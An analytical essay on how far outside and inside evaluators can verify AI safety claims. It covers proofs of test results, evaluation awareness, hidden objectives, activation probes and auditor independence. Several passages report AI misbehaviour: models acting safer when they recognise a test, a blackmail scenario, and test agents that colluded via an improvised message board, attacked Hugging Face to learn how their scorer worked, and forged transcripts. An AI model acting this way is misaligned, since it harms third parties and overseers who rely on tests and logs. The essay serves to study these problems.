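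Suppose a developer publishes a valid proof that its model refused 392 of 400 harmful prompts, or 98%. The developer chose the prompts, and each is a blunt request in a single English message. When attackers spread the same requests over several messages, the model refuses only 60%. After the test, the developer trained the model to be less cautious, and the version that customers use refuses only 85% of the original prompts. The proof is still valid because the committed weights did produce 392 refusals. But a reader who concludes that the product refuses 98% of harmful requests is wrong, because the proof covers neither multi-message attacks nor the version that customers use.

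Cryptography can also help customers detect whether a developer is serving a different model from the one tested. Customers could ask for proofs of randomly chosen replies and compare the weight hash with the one in the published test. If the developer used other weights for 10% of replies, and those replies differed from what the tested model would have written, checking 44 random replies would have a 99% chance of catching it. The proofs would also have to cover the hidden system prompt, since the developer can use it to change the model's behaviour without changing the weights.

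Cryptography can't correct a poor choice of prompts. It also can't stop a developer from repeating a test until it gets a good result, unless someone else controls the number of runs or the random choices. If a model gives a harmful answer to each prompt 1% of the time, a run of 400 prompts has a 1.8% chance of producing no harmful answers. A developer that made 100 such runs would have an 84% chance of getting at least one run with no harmful answers, and could publish a valid proof of that result.

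The best reply to Paris and colleagues is that proofs make some lies much harder to tell, even though others remain possible. Without a proof, an outsider who doubts the 98% figure has to ask whether the developer invented the answers, ran a different model, miscounted or chose easy prompts. If a proof covers the grading, and the prompts and grading rules are public, the main remaining question is whether the prompts were easy, which outsiders can investigate by reading them. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong similarly argues that countries that don't trust each other should build technical checks now, because the checks would reduce how much trust they need to cooperate.

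Proving a result this way works best when someone other than the developer chooses the test. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI and Singapore's institute supplied prompts that Google couldn't see, so Google couldn't pick easy ones or train on them. The method is weaker when a developer proves its own score on its own secret test, because the proof doesn't show whether the test is a good one and outsiders can't see the test to judge it.

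Paris and colleagues want researchers to combine technical verification with other kinds of checking and to draw on more disciplines. Their warning about misplaced trust applies most clearly to how developers would describe a proof. A company could use cryptography to support the claim "These weights refused 392 of these 400 prompts" but present the proof under the heading "Independently verified as safe", which it doesn't support.

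## What checking from outside cannot settle

The model's 94% refusal rate on the developer's 400 prompts may be a poor guide to how it treats real requests, even if an outsider reruns the prompts correctly and gets the same rate. If the developer also claims that the model has no hidden objectives, the rerun provides almost no evidence for or against that claim.

### How a reproduced result can mislead

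A model may recognise that it is being tested and refuse more often as a result. If it recognises 80% of the prompts as test questions and refuses all of those, but only 70% of the others, its score is 94% (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 70%). A real attacker's requests may look nothing like test questions, and the model would then refuse only about 70% of them. Rerunning the test wouldn't reveal this, because the model would recognise the same prompts again.

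Drew writes in *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They're Being Tested* that models are getting better at telling when they are being evaluated. In an open statement reported in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that developers are losing the ability to test a model while it believes nobody is watching. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise evaluations could look harmless during them and behave differently after release.

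These accounts describe a trend without giving a rate, and any rate would depend heavily on how it was measured. Researchers can ask a model whether a conversation is a test, count how often its reasoning mentions being tested, or compare its behaviour in scenarios that do and don't look like tests. Only the comparison shows whether awareness changed the score. In Deckenbach's experiment, models scored as safer without ever mentioning a test, so counting mentions would have given a rate of zero. Deceptive answers can also distort safety scores, since a grader may believe them.

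Tests that find bad behaviour can also mislead. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it serves. It found that many relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. The lead author of Anthropic's blackmail study told Transformer that his team closed off the model's harmless options. If the model planned to email the chief executive, for example, they added a line to the prompt saying that the chief executive was on a plane. Outsiders can rerun the scenario to confirm that the model will blackmail someone under those conditions, but they can't learn from it how often a model would do so in an ordinary office.

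Repeating a test cannot reveal an ability that the test failed to elicit. For example, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing the harness after the first run. An outsider who had perfectly reproduced that first run would have confirmed the lower score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Such tests may miss what a model can do as an agent with tools and several hours to work.

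The system in use may also differ from the one tested, and some systems are never released to the public. The main model in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an internal OpenAI model that no outsider could have tested.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends two questions that biologists ask when they discuss a paper: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does that support? In her example, researchers find less of a protein in treated cells and report that the treatment suppresses its production. The cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster, and repeating the measurement would not distinguish between the two explanations.

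### Claims about hidden objectives

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that observing a model's behaviour is not enough to verify some claims. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective whenever it might be under test produces the same test results as a model that never had one. By Zhu and Chang's criterion, those results can't settle the claim, because it is true of one model and false of the other. More prompts don't help if both models answer them all the same way.

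Seth and Sankarapu call the assurance behind a claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. The claim may still be true. They looked for claims with fragile assurance in 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents by comparing the access each document's evidence would require with the access outside evaluators routinely get. Evaluators lacked the access needed for at least one claim in each of the seven main cases.

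That survey is weaker than the logical argument. The two researchers checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text, and acknowledge that their ratings are partly judgements about what evaluators ought to be able to obtain. A company can comply with many of these rules by documenting its own procedures, even if nobody can verify the underlying claim.

The argument affects some safety claims much more than others.

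| Claim | Can tests of behaviour support it? |
|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of these prompts under these conditions | Yes |
| The model can do a particular dangerous task | Yes, one repeatable demonstration is enough |
| The model refuses 94% of customers' harmful requests | Only if the test resembles real use and the model doesn't behave better in tests |
| The model is below a danger threshold | Only if elicitation was strong and the model didn't hold back |
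| The model has no hidden objectives | Not if the model could conceal one throughout the test |

Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence to show that a model has an ability and to measure bias or robustness. They are less clear about danger thresholds. They list "bounded catastrophic capability" among the claims that behavioural tests can't support, but say such tests are often adequate for claims about narrow limits on capability. A claim that a model can't give much help with one kind of weapon could fall under either description.

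"Cannot verify" is also too strong for a model that hides its objectives imperfectly. If it would reveal them in one conversation in a thousand, then by the rule of three, finding nothing in 3,000 independent conversations would be good evidence that it has no hidden objectives. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of goals far beyond them. But if a model never reveals its objectives during a test, 3,000 clean conversations are not evidence either way. Behavioural evidence about hidden objectives therefore depends on an assumption about how well the model can hide them, and that assumption becomes less reliable as models improve.

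Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, over the next two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the models.

### A pilot that looks inside the model

Their alternative is to add measurements of a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The developer would make a claim about a specific behaviour, such as that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides the usual refusal rate, it would supply three pieces of evidence:

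1. **A linear probe.** This is a simple formula that predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for the behaviour.
2. **An activation-patching result.** The developer identifies parts of the model whose removal makes refusals drop sharply.
3. **A comparison from before and after safety training.** It should show that the relevant pattern appeared during that training.

An independent body would set minimum standards in advance, which the developer and the evaluator could raise but not lower. For example, the probe would have to rank a positive case above a negative one at least 95% of the time. The evaluator would then reproduce all three results inside a trusted execution environment, within a fixed computing budget such as one day on an H100 chip, and publish a verdict whatever the outcome.

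Some early results are promising. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if deception were rare, most of the flagged answers would be honest. Among 10,000 answers of which ten were deceptive, a probe would catch nine or ten and also flag about 100 honest ones. They also cite a contest to uncover a model's hidden objective, in which teams with tools for studying the model's internals did better than another team. That team had no access to the training data, so the contest doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

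The two researchers think probes and small patching experiments are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They consider full patching on models with more than 405 billion parameters a goal for later, because they believe enclaves can't yet run such models securely without prohibitive overhead. Peng and colleagues, however, rate the overhead of enclaves as low. The before-and-after comparison also requires the weights from before safety training, which companies may not want to share.

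Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that the pilot might replace fragile behavioural evidence with fragile internal evidence. A probe can give repeatable results without detecting what makes the model safe, and a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. They hope that agreement among three kinds of evidence would make this less likely. If the pilot fails, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

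The pilot is also limited to claims that an evaluator can check against a set of test cases. This includes the claim that a model refuses certain requests, but not the claim that it has no hidden objectives. The pilot could therefore show that outsiders can reproduce internal measurements without showing that those measurements can settle the claims that prompted the proposal.

### What inside access adds

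Seth and Sankarapu take their categories of access from a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*. The categories are behavioural access, access to documents, and partial or full access to the model's internals. Logs and conversations with staff add evidence. Each kind of access lets outsiders answer different questions.

| Access | A question it can help answer | What can still go wrong |
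|---|---|---|
| A public account | How does the product respond to these requests? | The model may recognise the test |
| Internal documents | Did the company set its threshold before it saw the score? | The documents may be incomplete |
| Weights and activations | Does further training bring out an ability that ordinary prompts missed? | The evaluator may misread internal signals |
| Logs | Did customers receive the system that the company tested? | The logs may have gaps, or an agent may have altered them |
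| Staff | Did the company drop an unfavourable test? | Staff may not know, or may not say |

More access does not always make a given claim easier to check. An evaluator who has a model's weights but not its deployment logs can study the model in detail without knowing whether customers use it.

Brundage and colleagues warn against the similar mistake of auditing one component and drawing conclusions about a whole company. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for companies with highly capable models. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on company statements and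 a broader look at the organisation.

At AAL-4, the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet. Even the best current report by auditors with inside access therefore cannot rule out that the company misled them.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face could see the attack on its own systems, but the agents' messages and reasoning were in OpenAI's records, so an outsider could not have worked out why the attack happened.

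METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR employees and a Redwood researcher working for METR found during six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board they had improvised in software used for installing packages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

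Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that served as proof of success. But they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. Although OpenAI hadn't included such a check, the agents looked for ways to fool the scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

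The agents also developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%. All the cases it saw were small experiments, though it may have missed more sophisticated ones. Anyone who relies on the logs of an agent's test has to consider that the agent may have tampered with them.

OpenAI gave METR the messages and transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions, but the investigators couldn't query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. For their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. If they had left after the two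 days originally planned, they would have had a much smaller sample, weighted towards agents involved in the attack.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and agreed seven questions with METR, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including training and planned fixes, could take weeks or months.

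The published report gives the access terms, methods, counts and known gaps in detail, but readers have to take several things on trust. OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR had to paraphrase others. The transcripts were so long that METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

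METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledges that some of its drafting decisions were affected by concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

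### Evaluators inside the companies

METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from the inside to assess the risk of AI agents getting out of control at those companies, and published its assessment in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It lists a second exercise, covering August to October 2026, in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

In September 2026, several AI company leaders called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. In the middle of the month, Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also expressed interest. At the end of the month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with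 an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

The terms were disputed from the start. Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. On September 18, more than 100 researchers and practitioners published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators that have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture would fail the first condition if its other work for Anthropic counts as significant.

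The letter sets four more conditions. Companies should bring in several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should be able to release their findings and evidence, with a time-limited redaction process only to protect interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property. They should be protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unflattering report. They should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work. OpenAI's right to remove any non-public information from METR's report was much broader than the letter would allow.

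Money can compromise an evaluator's independence even if nobody pays for a particular result. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Some of the outside evaluators received funding from developers they helped evaluate. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with them because it needs unreleased models and free computing power. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with company employees.

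Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few qualified people. NPR reports an estimate that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Evaluators also have little power to insist on better terms. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this.

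Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the problem that better access won't necessarily lead to useful findings. An evaluator could spend a year in a company's office without learning whether a claim is true if nobody had decided which claim to test or what result would refute it.

Companies may also ignore what evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Casper, who also led the 2024 paper on access, and his colleagues identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. They also looked for policy responses to a wider group of 211 findings and found 40, only one of which involved binding action.

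A company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded, so these figures don't show that companies ignored 86% of the findings. Outsiders can't tell a quiet fix from no fix by reading the public record. The Belfer Center study concludes that formal rules for response, repair and follow-up, like those in other industries, could make companies act more consistently.

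### Combining inside and outside checks

An inside evaluator's report is also a published claim, so outsiders can check it by many of the standards they apply to a system card. It should list the exact claims examined, the systems and dates covered, and the methods used. It should also state who chose the data, who paid, what the company could remove and where the evaluators disagreed, since these details seldom reveal anything dangerous.

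An outsider could rerun the public prompts and again find a 94% refusal rate, but the test could still be a poor guide to real use. An inside evaluator could check this by drawing a random sample of 300 harmful requests from customer logs. If the model had refused only 255 of them (85%), the gap would be too large to attribute to chance. The evaluator could publish the counts and grading rules without revealing any customer's conversation.

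Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator sampled and graded the requests properly. The evaluator could make this easier to check later by publishing a commitment to the sample and the grades, so that a second evaluator with access could regrade the same 300 requests. If the second evaluator counted 270 refusals, the report should give both counts and explain which kinds of answers the two graded differently.

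Outsiders can also point inside evaluators to problems. Someone who discovers that refusals drop to 82% with British spelling can't tell what caused the drop or whether customers have exploited it, but an evaluator with training records and logs may find out. Outsiders can also notice when an inside report is out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once their key assumptions no longer hold. If a report names the model snapshot and safeguards it covers, anyone who sees the company announce a new version can tell that the old finding may no longer apply.
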